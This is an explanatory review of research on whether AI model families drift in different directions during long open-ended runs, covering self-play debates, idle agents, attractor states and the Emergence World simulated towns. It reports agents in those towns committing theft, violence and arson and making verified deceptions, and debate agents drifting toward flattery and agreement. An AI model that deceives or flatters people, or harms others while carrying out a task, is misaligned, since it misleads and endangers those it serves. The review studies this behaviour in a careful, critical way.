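# Do AI Model Families Drift in Different Directions in Identical Open Environments?

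## What the question means and what would answer it

In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran several copies of a simulated town, each with ten AI agents. The roles, rules and starting money were the same in every copy, and only the language model behind the agents differed. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents were alive after fifteen days and none had committed a crime. With xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten were dead within four days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, *Emergence World*, 2026).

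Behavioural drift is the change in what such agents do over a long run, without any further training. Researchers have begun to ask whether its direction depends on the model. If it does, Claude agents would tend to change in one way in a given setting and Grok agents in another, and the same difference would tend to appear if the run were repeated. What happened in the two towns is consistent with that idea, but there are other possible explanations. Chance could have started a feud in one town. The Grok agents could have been violent from the first hour, in which case their behaviour changed little. The software around the agents could also have suited one model better than the other.

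### Terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its weights are numbers that determine how probable each continuation is, and they are fixed once training ends. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of continuation is.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. In a language-model agent, a language model picks the actions, but it needs software around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold supplies the prompt, stores notes, offers tools such as a web browser, and runs a loop in which it calls the model, carries out the action the model picked, and calls the model again with the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" in much the same way, for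 the tools and the code that joins them to the model. An agent can behave very differently from the bare model inside it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, but describes the evidence so far as preliminary.

Context is the text the model receives in one call. Memory is what the scaffold keeps between calls and can put back into the context later. The context has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), so during a long run the scaffold must leave things out or summarise them.

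A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok. A version is one released member of a family, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's lineage is its base model, its training data, the methods that shaped it afterwards, and any teacher model it learned to imitate. Lineage only partly follows family, because a developer can build a new version on a new base model or train it on the outputs of a competitor's model.

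An open environment is a setting where agents largely choose what to do, with many possible actions and no single correct outcome. A run is one complete execution of the environment from its starting state, and a repeat run starts from that same state. Self-play is interaction between copies of one model, and mixed play is interaction between different models.

In this report, drift is change in the behaviour of an agent or a population over a run while the weights stay fixed. Its direction is the pattern of which measured behaviours rise and which fall. The literature uses the word in several senses. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, uses it for variation between answers when the same prompt is given to the same model many times, rather than change over time. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses it for the gradual loss of a user's instructions over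 a conversation. Drift as defined here need not be a loss, so a town that becomes more orderly has also drifted.

### How behaviour changes while the weights do not

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent's behaviour as the combined result of the model's weights, the scaffold and the current context. Even if the weights and the scaffold's code stay fixed, the context changes with every step, partly because the agent keeps adding to it.

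An agent in a simulated town might give a neighbour a slightly sharp answer. The scaffold saves the exchange to memory and adds it to the model's context when the two meet again. The model is then continuing a text that contains a quarrel, so a second sharp answer is more likely than the first was. The scaffold saves that answer too, and the neighbour, which has its own memory, replies in kind. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a milder case of the same loop, in which one needlessly wordy reply sets a precedent for later wordiness.

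Experiments support the claim that memory affects action. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same model the same request with no memory, neutral memories or biased memories, and counts how many settings of the resulting tool call change. Neutral memories changed little, while biased memories changed a good deal in every model tested, so the effect depends mostly on what the memories contain. Memories also affect tasks beyond their original subject. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) had users ask coding agents to skip confirmation during low-stakes chores. The agents later skipped confirmation and checks on simulated high-stakes tasks, including tasks from everyday life.

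A single pass round the loop may change almost nothing. The case for drift rests on repetition, and Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, made it early, in a set-up with no memory system and no tools. A model receives a text and an instruction and produces a new text, which becomes the input to the next copy of the model:

text(i+1) = LLM(task, text(i))

They ran such chains for fifty steps from twenty human-written texts and tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The distribution of these properties often differed significantly between the first and last steps, because biases too small to notice in one output had added up.

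In a made-up example, a tendency keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step and the model adds a push of 0.1, so x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 0.1. Starting from zero, the tendency reaches 0.1 after one step and about 0.65 after ten, and eventually settles at 1. In a second model, which also starts from zero but has a push of −0.1, it settles at −1. The two models are 0.2 apart after one step, which a short test might well miss, but 2 apart in the long run.

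The drift in this example stops, as it does whenever the old value fades a little at each step. *Drift No More?* proposes a model of this kind, with added randomness, to explain why measured divergence in conversations settles at an equilibrium. The tendency grows without limit if nothing fades, and swings back and forth if each step overcorrects the last. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reviews work that has found some loops converge, some oscillate and some wander, so feedback alone does not guarantee steady movement in one direction.

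An attractor is a region that runs tend to move towards and then stay in. Perez and colleagues estimated attractors by fitting a straight line, final value = I + s × initial value. When the slope s is near zero, the starting text has little effect on the final value and the attractor is strong. The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), where the initial and final values on the line are equal. They found stronger attraction under loose instructions, such as to continue a text or take inspiration from it, than under tight ones, such as to rephrase it. This is a reason to look for model-specific drift in open environments, where the task does little to constrain behaviour.

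### Five claims of rising strength

"Models drift differently" can mean at least five things, and evidence for a weak version often does duty for a strong one.

The weakest claim is that models differ from the start. Any comparison of their first responses, before feedback has had time to act, can establish this. In a long simulation, it is hard to say when the start ends. Agents in the Grok town, for example, were already punching one another within hours.

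A stronger claim is that models move apart over time, which requires measurements at several points and a gap that widens. If one town has five more thefts a day than another in the first week and five more in the second, the models differ but have not diverged. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, provide this kind of evidence. They had copies of the same model debate each other for twenty turns on each of twenty controversial topics, and plotted the replies as points in a space of textual features. The paths of the different models began in a shared region and separated turn by turn. Every conversation on a topic opened with the same neutral statement, which probably made the early replies more alike, so some of the later separation may be existing differences that the opening had masked.

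The next claim is that the movement recurs when the run is repeated. One run per model cannot show this, however long it lasts or however many agents take part. Ko and Geiping repeated some of their self-play settings over three random seeds and found that the conversations ended in similar regions. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied a single model, Qwen3-122B. Eight copies of it discussed a budget for thirty rounds and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. In a scenario about community grants, extraversion and neuroticism rose in all eight runs, relative to copies that had held no discussion. In a scenario about retraining workers, agreeableness fell in all eight and openness in seven. The total movement, summed over the five traits, was almost the same in both scenarios (0.92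 and 0.91 points), but its direction was repeatable within each scenario and differed between them. A model can therefore drift in a repeatable direction in one environment without drifting that way everywhere, so a claim that it does drift that way everywhere needs evidence from several environments.

To show that a model family shares a direction of drift, a study must test several versions from each of several families in the same environment. Versions within a family must then drift more like one another than like versions from other families. A study with one version per developer cannot separate the effect of family from the effect of version, so its findings about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast may or may not apply to other versions of Claude and Grok.

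The strongest claim is that lineage causes models in a family to drift in the same direction. Resemblance within a family is not enough to show this, because sister versions also share default settings, similar tool-call formats and perhaps an accidental good fit with a particular scaffold. The best evidence would come from training copies of one base model on different data or under different teachers, with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the direction of drift changes with the data or teacher. Developers can run this experiment, and so can outsiders with open-weight models. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to rely on comparisons, which can rule out some rival explanations but seldom all of them.

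### Measuring direction

To compare directions, write an agent's or a town's behaviour at time t as a list of numbers, the vector x(t). The entries may be counts, such as thefts per day or votes per agent. They may also be coordinates that a text-analysis program assigns to a reply; Ko and Geiping used 384 of these. Drift over a run of length T is the difference between end and start:

d = x(T) − x(0)

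For two models A and B, the gap at the end is the gap at the start plus the difference between their drifts. The first two claims rest on this arithmetic. If a study reports only how its runs ended, readers can't tell how much of the final gap came from drift.

The cosine of the angle between two drift vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means directions at right angles, and −1 means opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a slow drift and a fast one in the same direction have a cosine of 1.

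Here is an invented example with two behaviours, rule violations and public posts, in suitable units. Each model has three runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (4, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Model B | (−1, 4) | (0, 5) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Model A drifts mainly towards more violations, and model B towards more posts. The dot product of their mean drifts is 4×0 + 1×4 = 4, and the lengths are √17, or about 4.12, and 4. The cosine is therefore 4/16.49, or about 0.24, an angle of about 76 degrees. This is hard to interpret without knowing how much runs of the same model differ. The cosines between A's runs are 0.97, 0.94 and 0.83, and those between B's runs are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.84. Runs of the same model are much closer in direction than the two means are, as we would expect if each model had its own direction of drift, though three runs per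 model are too few for a conventional significance test to detect this.

A single run of each model can still mislead. Across the nine ways to pair a run of A with a run of B, the cosine ranges from −0.24 to 0.79. The highest value comes from pairing the third run of each model, and anyone who had only those two runs would have concluded that the models drift in much the same direction.

The cosine also depends on seemingly harmless choices, such as units. If posts are counted in units a tenth the size, the mean drifts become (4, 10) and (0, 40), and their cosine rises from 0.24 to 0.93 even though the agents' behavior is the same. Researchers usually address this by dividing each measure by its typical spread before comparing, and by choosing the measures before looking at the results. The number of measures matters too. Unrelated directions can easily have a cosine of 0.24 when there are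 only two measures, but with 384 independent measures of equal spread, chance would rarely produce one above 0.15.

Random variation in a model's answers can also look like drift. Nicholson sent identical prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, where many users expect identical answers, and the number of distinct answers was 24 per cent of the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7 it was 99 per cent. The test measured only differences in wording, so most of the answers may not have differed in meaning. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, copies of Qwen that held no discussion between two questionnaires still "drifted" by 0.76 and 0.71 points in the two scenarios, against 1.68 and 1.63 for those that did. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, the copies that held no discussion had a drift of exactly zero, while the others still scored 1.23 and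 1.09. This suggests that between a quarter and a third of the others' earlier score was due to chance. The score adds up absolute changes, so random increases and decreases accumulate, whereas in a signed vector they tend to cancel over many agents. For either kind of score, the best guard against mistaking noise for drift is a control group that does nothing for the same length of time.

Finally, the choice of T can determine the answer. In a loop that oscillates, the sign of d depends on when the observer stops. If one population dies on day 4 and another survives to day 15, comparing their final states means comparing four days of drift with fifteen.

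### Agents, runs, versions and families

Agents sit within runs, runs within versions and versions within families, and a claim about one level needs several independent cases at that level. Ten agents in one town read the same noticeboard and react to the same fires, and if one starts a feud, it may change how the other nine behave. For a claim about what the model tends to do, such a town is therefore one observation. Ecologists call counting the ten agents separately pseudoreplication. Zheng and colleagues estimated that, in the worst of four cases in their own data, treating eight agents in a run as independent would have overstated the effective sample size almost twofold. In other cases they found no sign of dependence, so dependence has to be measured each time.

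The same reasoning applies to versions and families. A study of four families, with three versions per family, five runs per version and ten agents per run, contains 60 runs and 600 agents. But it has only five observations for a claim about one version and three for a claim about one family. Adding more agents to each run would not change either number.

The levels also depend on each version staying the same. Developers who serve models over the internet can change a model without changing its name. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their DeepSeek runs with discussion used a different provider identifier from their runs without it, and that they had no record of the exact revisions. Any difference between the two groups of runs could therefore be due to a difference between models rather than to discussion.

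### What "identical" leaves out

Any two runs will differ in some ways, but only the differences that the agents did not cause are a problem for the comparison. If the agents in one town burn down their library and those in another do not, the two groups then face different surroundings. The agents caused that difference, so it is part of the drift.

Live information can create differences between otherwise identical environments. The towns in Emergence World shared a schedule for weather and news, but their agents could also search the open internet, which experimenters don't control. Akkil and colleagues note that an operator can switch off the live signals for a stricter comparison.

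Each model in that study also ran with its vendor's default temperature and context window, so an equal number of days did not mean an equal amount of remembered past. A model with a shorter window may lose the record of an old quarrel, and so break a feedback loop, for reasons unrelated to its dispositions. The Grok version also answered without a separate stage of reasoning. The prompt differed slightly between models because it told each agent the name of the model it ran on, and a model may have read a good deal in training about how Claude or Grok is supposed to behave.

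The hardest thing to equalise is how well a scaffold suits a model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports the effect of adding one short instruction that encouraged an agent to stop and report difficulties. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, the mean score rose in all four configurations tested, by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, the changes were small and had no consistent direction. A scaffold shared by every model will fit some better than others, but if an experimenter tunes a scaffold to each model, the agents no longer receive the same instructions.

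## Agents without a task and models talking to themselves

Taking the task away removes part of the problem of scaffolds that suit some models better than others, because an agent without a task can't fail at it. Such an environment is also easy to build, since it takes only a prompt that lets the model do anything and a way to feed its output back in. Some researchers let one agent work alone and read its own notes, while others let copies of a model write to each other.

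### The "spiritual bliss" state

An early report of models talking to themselves appeared in May 2025 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's pre-release tests. Testers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or stretches of blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 thirty-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 copies of the same spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and wrote that it had emerged without intentional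 training and that they had found no comparable state.

In their review of earlier work, Ko and Geiping apply the figure of 90 per cent to the whole progression. Anthropic gave that figure only for the turn to philosophy and wrote "most" for the later spiritual themes. The two stages need separate figures because a conversation that turns to the topic of consciousness within a few messages shows how the model starts, and only the later move from philosophy to silence is drift, a change over the run.

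Even when automated audits gave the model a specific job or role, it entered the same state within fifty turns in about 13 per cent of interactions. One audit began with plans for a darknet network and ended in Buddhist vocabulary. But when the copies could end their conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before any bliss. Someone who saw only these short conversations would have had no reason to expect the bliss in the longer ones.

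Anthropic did not run other developers' models in the same set-up. The card mentions that the state was also seen in other Claude models, but it can't show that the state is peculiar to Claude. Informal work soon included other developers' models. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes thirty-turn conversations between copies of one model after a prompt such as "talk about anything", and reports that different models ended up in different places. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned to engineering. In one conversation they revised a "Growth Contract" through several numbered versions, and each copy asked the other for personal details that neither had.

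In *Mapping LLM Attractor States*, Bricknell (2026) tried to map a given model's attractors and test how much disturbance they withstand. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, runs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 fall into distinct clusters, and the input conversation predicts which cluster a run will reach. If so, one model can have several attractors, and a single opening prompt may reveal only one of them. Claude Opus 4 could likewise have several, with the bliss state being the one most easily reached from an invitation to talk freely with another AI.

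### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

The first comparison with repeat runs used single agents. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models from four developers three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the agent could reason, read and write persistent memory, and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. The agent's closing note became the input to the next cycle. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

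Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In "systematic production", the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent studied ant colonies and devised a route-finding algorithm in which ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. It worked out when a two-path version would be stable, wrote a test program it could not run, and finally found four bugs in the program.

In "methodological self-inquiry", the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. It recorded the prediction as false and designed a looser one. In "recursive conceptualization", which is closer to philosophy, a Claude Opus agent took the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and asked the same about its own identity from cycle to cycle.

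| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The paper has no statistical test of whether runs of one model agree, but its labels are enough for a simple one, which I calculated separately from Szeider's work. Three runs of a model form three pairs, so six models give 18 same-model pairs. Both runs have the same label in 11 of these: three pairs each for GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1, one each for Sonnet 4 and Gemini, and none for Grok. All 18 runs together form 153 pairs, and 48 of those share a label (21 + 6 + 21). If the model made no difference, we would expect about 18 × 48/153, or 5.6, agreements among the 18 same-model pairs. Assigning the same labels to the runs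 at random gives 11 or more agreements about 1.2 per cent of the time.

So the model probably matters, but it is harder to say whether the family does. Runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 agreed in all nine pairs, while runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 agreed in only three of nine. Opus 4.1 also agreed with xAI's Grok 4 in three of nine pairs, and with Google's Gemini in six.

This result depends on how finely the runs are sorted. Experimenting on oneself is similar to philosophizing about oneself, and the Gemini agent above spent several cycles on a theory of its own nature before testing it. If the two categories are merged, the Anthropic models agree in all nine pairs, and same-model agreement rises from 11 of 18 pairs to 16, the most possible when the runs split seven to eleven. Under this sorting, OpenAI's agents build things, Anthropic's and Google's study themselves, and Grok's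 do either. Szeider based the categories on these same 18 runs and does not report having a second reader sort them without knowing the model, so the data can't show which sorting is better.

The settings also differed between models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.2. Output per call was limited to 1,200 tokens for Sonnet 4 and 4,096 for Opus 4.1, which complicates the comparison that a test of the Claude family depends on. Temperature can't fully explain why some models' repeat runs agreed, although a low setting could contribute. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both ran at temperature 0, but GPT-5 did the same kind of thing in all three runs while Grok 4 did a different kind in each.

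The operator's replies are a bigger concern. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 sent an average of 8.3 and 7.7 messages per run, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. An agent decides when to write, so the number of messages is part of its behaviour, but the wording of the replies is not. In the Opus run described above, the operator challenged a comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and the agent turned from analogy to scientific theories of consciousness. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the run ended on the theme of finitude. The Claude agents therefore had far more human conversation to build on than the OpenAI agents, some of it philosophical.

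None of this is good evidence of drift. Szeider reports that agents in the project group set themselves tasks immediately and that agents in the philosophical group turned inward from the start. The table gives each run one label for all ten cycles, so it can't show a change of direction within a run. It mainly records a difference in starting behaviour that recurs for some models and persists for ten cycles.

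A side experiment comes closer to separating a model from its context. After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave each of the 18 histories to each of the six models and asked the model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Models therefore read histories from other models as if they were their own. Different models gave very different answers to the same histories. On the GPT-5 histories, GPT-5 averaged 1.0 and Sonnet 4 averaged 7.3. The same model could also answer very differently when given different histories. Grok 4 averaged 1.0 on its own and 9.3 on Sonnet 4's. These ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they show that behaviour depends on both the weights and the accumulated text. They also show that text influences some models less than others, since GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7 on any model's histories.

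### Debates between copies of one model

Detecting drift requires measuring the same thing early and late, as Ko and Geiping did in the self-play debates introduced earlier. One copy of the model received reasons to support a proposition and the other received reasons to oppose it, on subjects from zoos and school uniforms to the death penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's debates stopped after ten turns because of cost, so its endpoint was measured earlier than the other models'.

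The 384 coordinates of each reply came from a text embedding model, which tends to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. Left as they are, such lists would mostly sort the replies by subject, with everything about zoos in one place. Ko and Geiping therefore subtracted the average for the topic from each reply's list e:

x = e − (average of e over all replies on the same topic)

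What remains reflects how a reply differs from other replies about zoos. It is in these coordinates that the models' paths separate.

To measure how far apart the paths end, Ko and Geiping computed a basin separation score for each model. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their own centre, and D(A, B) the average squared distance between a final reply of A and one of B. The score divides the distance to the nearest other model by the model's own spread:

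S(A) = D(A, nearest B) / W(A)

It ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping read any value above 1 as a sign that a model's region lies apart from its nearest neighbour's. But the score can't fall below 1. If g is the distance between the two centres, elementary algebra gives D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + g², and so

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + g²) / W(A)

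Two models with identical distributions of final replies would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2 because their nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash, has an unusually small spread.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between the centres, which is more informative. For Nemotron and Gemini Flash, the published figures imply a squared distance of about 0.115. If the two models had the same true centre, the scatter of twenty topics would produce about 0.02. The centres therefore differ, even for the model with the lowest score, though the regions around them are wide. The silhouette score also supports a difference between models. It compares how close each endpoint is to its own group and to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a two-dimensional projection, grouping by model gave 0.066 and grouping by topic gave −0.032. The score for models is small but unlikely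 to be due to chance, since fewer than one in a thousand random relabellings matched it.

The debate format does not seem to have caused the result, since the paths still separated by model when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". The broad layout also stayed the same with a different embedding model with 768 dimensions. Ko and Geiping plot their three-seed repeats but do not quantify how much closer one model's repeats were to each other than to other models.

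The study did not compare model families, and its evidence about them is mixed. In the two-dimensional projection, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are each other's nearest neighbours, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano are not. In the full space, Gemini Flash is the nearest neighbour of every other model, including the Claude and OpenAI pairs, partly because the measure favours neighbours with a small spread.

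### What an embedding can and cannot show

Embeddings are useful here mainly because they can detect differences between two sets of texts that nobody thought to look for, but they don't identify what those differences are. Two models could separate because they express different opinions, or because their texts differ in length, use of bold type and how often they thank people. The separation is also little evidence of how an agent would act with tools and something at stake. A model that drifts towards flowery prose in a debate may still run a shop exactly as before.

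Nor does closeness mean agreement. Ko and Geiping observed that Grok's supporters and opponents became similar in the embedding space while their stances stayed apart, whereas for the Gemini and GPT models closeness went with softer positions. To find out what the regions contained, they had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each reply for a number of traits. Averages for the first three turns and for turns 18 to 20 give a direct view of drift:

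| Model | Flattery, early → late | Agreement, early → late | Comments on the conversation itself, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.80 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.02 → 0.15 |
| Nemotron | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.07 → 0.48 |
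| Grok 4.1 | 0.35 → 0.15 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.07 |

Flattery is the most interesting column because all six models start between 0.34 and 0.40, then three rise and three fall. This difference in direction is easier to interpret than a separation in 384 dimensions. Agreement and comments on the conversation rise in all six models, with Claude Haiku far above the others on comments. The scores come from one judge model, and the averages may include debates against other models as well as self-play, so the partner could account for some of the change.

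The transcripts are consistent with the scores. Late in a debate about medical marijuana, copies of GPT-4o mini mostly praised each other's dedication. Nemotron repeated slogans word for word. Claude Haiku 4.5 offered to "gently interrupt this pattern". Claude Opus 4.5 shifted towards symbolic reflection, and what appears to be one of its debates ends with lines such as "Stillness shared". This resembles the bliss state of Claude Opus 4, but it appeared after only ten turns and in a debate with assigned sides. Haiku 4.5, from the same family and generation as Opus 4.5, instead pointed out the loop and tried to leave it.

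Without assigned sides, each model's stated opinions settled at their own level of support for the propositions, with Grok above the midpoint and Claude Haiku below it. These opinions did not become steadily more extreme, although a reader might have expected that from the embeddings alone.

### A narrowing that many models share

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied interactions much longer than twenty turns. They let three copies of a model interact for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or reward, and did this three times for each of five models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and one they call GPT-4-mini. The agents had a buffer of recent dialogue and a searchable long-term memory of their own history.

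Kong and colleagues embedded the text of every ten rounds and measured its distance from the first ten, as one minus the cosine. New words kept appearing throughout, yet the distance soon levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged 0.192. In a separate analysis they measured each round's distance from the first round and fitted the first 50 rounds with a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

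D(t) = L × (1 − e^(−γ(t−1)))

Here L is the level at which the curve flattens, and γ sets how fast it gets there. The made-up tendency in the first section follows the same kind of curve. Fits to those first 50 of 1,000 rounds predicted fairly well where a run would settle. They predicted the average distance over rounds 951 to 1,000 with a mean error of 0.060, and the predicted and actual distances had a correlation of 0.69.

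A conversation can stop moving away from its start without narrowing, so Kong and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains, relative to the set's size. The models' score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs. On six matched topics, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.313 higher than the models. The two comparisons divide the text differently, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but the second difference is much larger. Most of the models' lack of variety was probably there near the beginning, and it increased only slightly during the runs.

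Other evidence of narrowing is stronger. Kong and colleagues took the most and least frequent words of the early rounds and tracked them for 200 rounds. At the end, 92 per cent of the frequent words were still in use, compared with 17 per cent of the rare ones, and all five main models showed the same pattern. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the vocabulary of individual replies also shrank, and successive replies shared more wording. This overlap rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

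Kong and colleagues also tried to prevent the narrowing with thirteen kinds of change, including higher temperature, different prompts, no memory and a mixture of models, but none reliably restored coherent variety. Training one model for diversity made its runs differ more from one another, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. A single model reading its own output levelled off in the same way as a group, so feedback from a model's own text may be enough to cause the narrowing, regardless of who made the model.

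Models can all narrow and still drift in different directions, because narrowing is a loss of spread and their averages can move apart as the spread shrinks. Kong and colleagues measured how the averages moved by projecting the text of the first and last 30 rounds onto axes built from pairs of opposites, such as "ask" and "state". DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna all moved from statements towards questions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna also moved towards collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualism. GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached in tone, while the other three became warmer.

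The two OpenAI models thus moved in opposite directions on both of the axes that divided the four models. This is evidence against a direction common to the whole GPT family, at least in this environment and across versions that far apart. The evidence is not strong, because the axes are hand-made, each model had only a few runs, and the paper's supplement describes the models as moving in the same direction on several axes where the main text describes them as diverging.

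Repeat runs of the same model also differed from one another. Kong and colleagues clustered ten-round stretches of each model's runs, and the clusters matched individual runs more closely than they matched early, middle and late stages. Some clusters appeared in every run and others in only one. The cluster centres were close together, with an average cosine distance of 0.162, so the clusters may be variations within one broad region for each model.

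The five models became no harder to tell apart as their conversations narrowed. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on separate 200-round runs to identify a model from samples of its text, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It was right 93 per cent of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99 per cent in the last 200. The probability it gave to the correct model rose by 0.041, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

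## Simulated towns run by one model each

Agents in Emergence World can steal, pass laws, set fire to buildings and die, and a program can count how often each of these happens. Unlike what a model writes in a conversation or debate, these events have consequences beyond the next reply. Akkil and colleagues ran four towns with one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. A fifth town mixed all four models.

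### How the town works

The town has more than 40 locations and runs on New York time. Agents can act only by calling tools, and there are over 120 of them. About 30 are always available, such as those for walking, sending a message or writing a diary. About 40 more appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests they are relevant. Up to 50 depend on circumstances. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station.

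The scaffold keeps three kinds of memory for each agent: a timestamped record of events, a diary in which the agent sums up its experience, and a list of its relationships. The prompt for each turn includes the relationships under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions", so an old quarrel can keep reappearing in the model's context.

Each agent has four needs, scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Energy falls constantly, and the prompt includes a warning in capitals that the agent will die if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on grants. It can also ask another agent for credits or steal up to ten at once.

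Any agent can propose a law. Under the town's constitution, a proposal passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it. With ten agents alive, it needs seven supporters, counting the proposer. An automated administrator then carries out the decision, which may add an article to the constitution, create a tool, or create or remove an agent.

Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as forbidden, but the instructions they reproduce are less clear. The prompt suggests restoring influence through "physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)" and then adds that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls it an extreme crime to be used only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Some of the ten roles also encourage conflict. The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict" by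 means that include physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can".

Akkil and colleagues write that the tools for crime exist to create moral dilemmas. The number of crimes therefore depends partly on what a model does when its role conflicts with the rules. A model that fully plays its character may commit many crimes in the simulation but few in a job where its instructions don't conflict.

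### The results

Akkil and colleagues scored each town on eleven indicators. They counted only successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as crimes. The rows on buildings and tools give the share of each that at least three of the ten agents used.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time until the last death | – | – | about 4 days | within 7 days |
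| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 |
| Votes cast | 332 on 58 proposals | moderate number | few | none |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 |
| Buildings visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% |
| Standard tools used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% |

Press coverage turned these figures into a ranking of models. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest, described Grok's town as going extinct after 183 crimes, and wrote that the GPT-5-mini agents forgot to prioritise their own survival. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026) attributed each outcome to the model's training, and Grok's collapse to xAI's looser restrictions. The study did not vary training, so it can't support that explanation.

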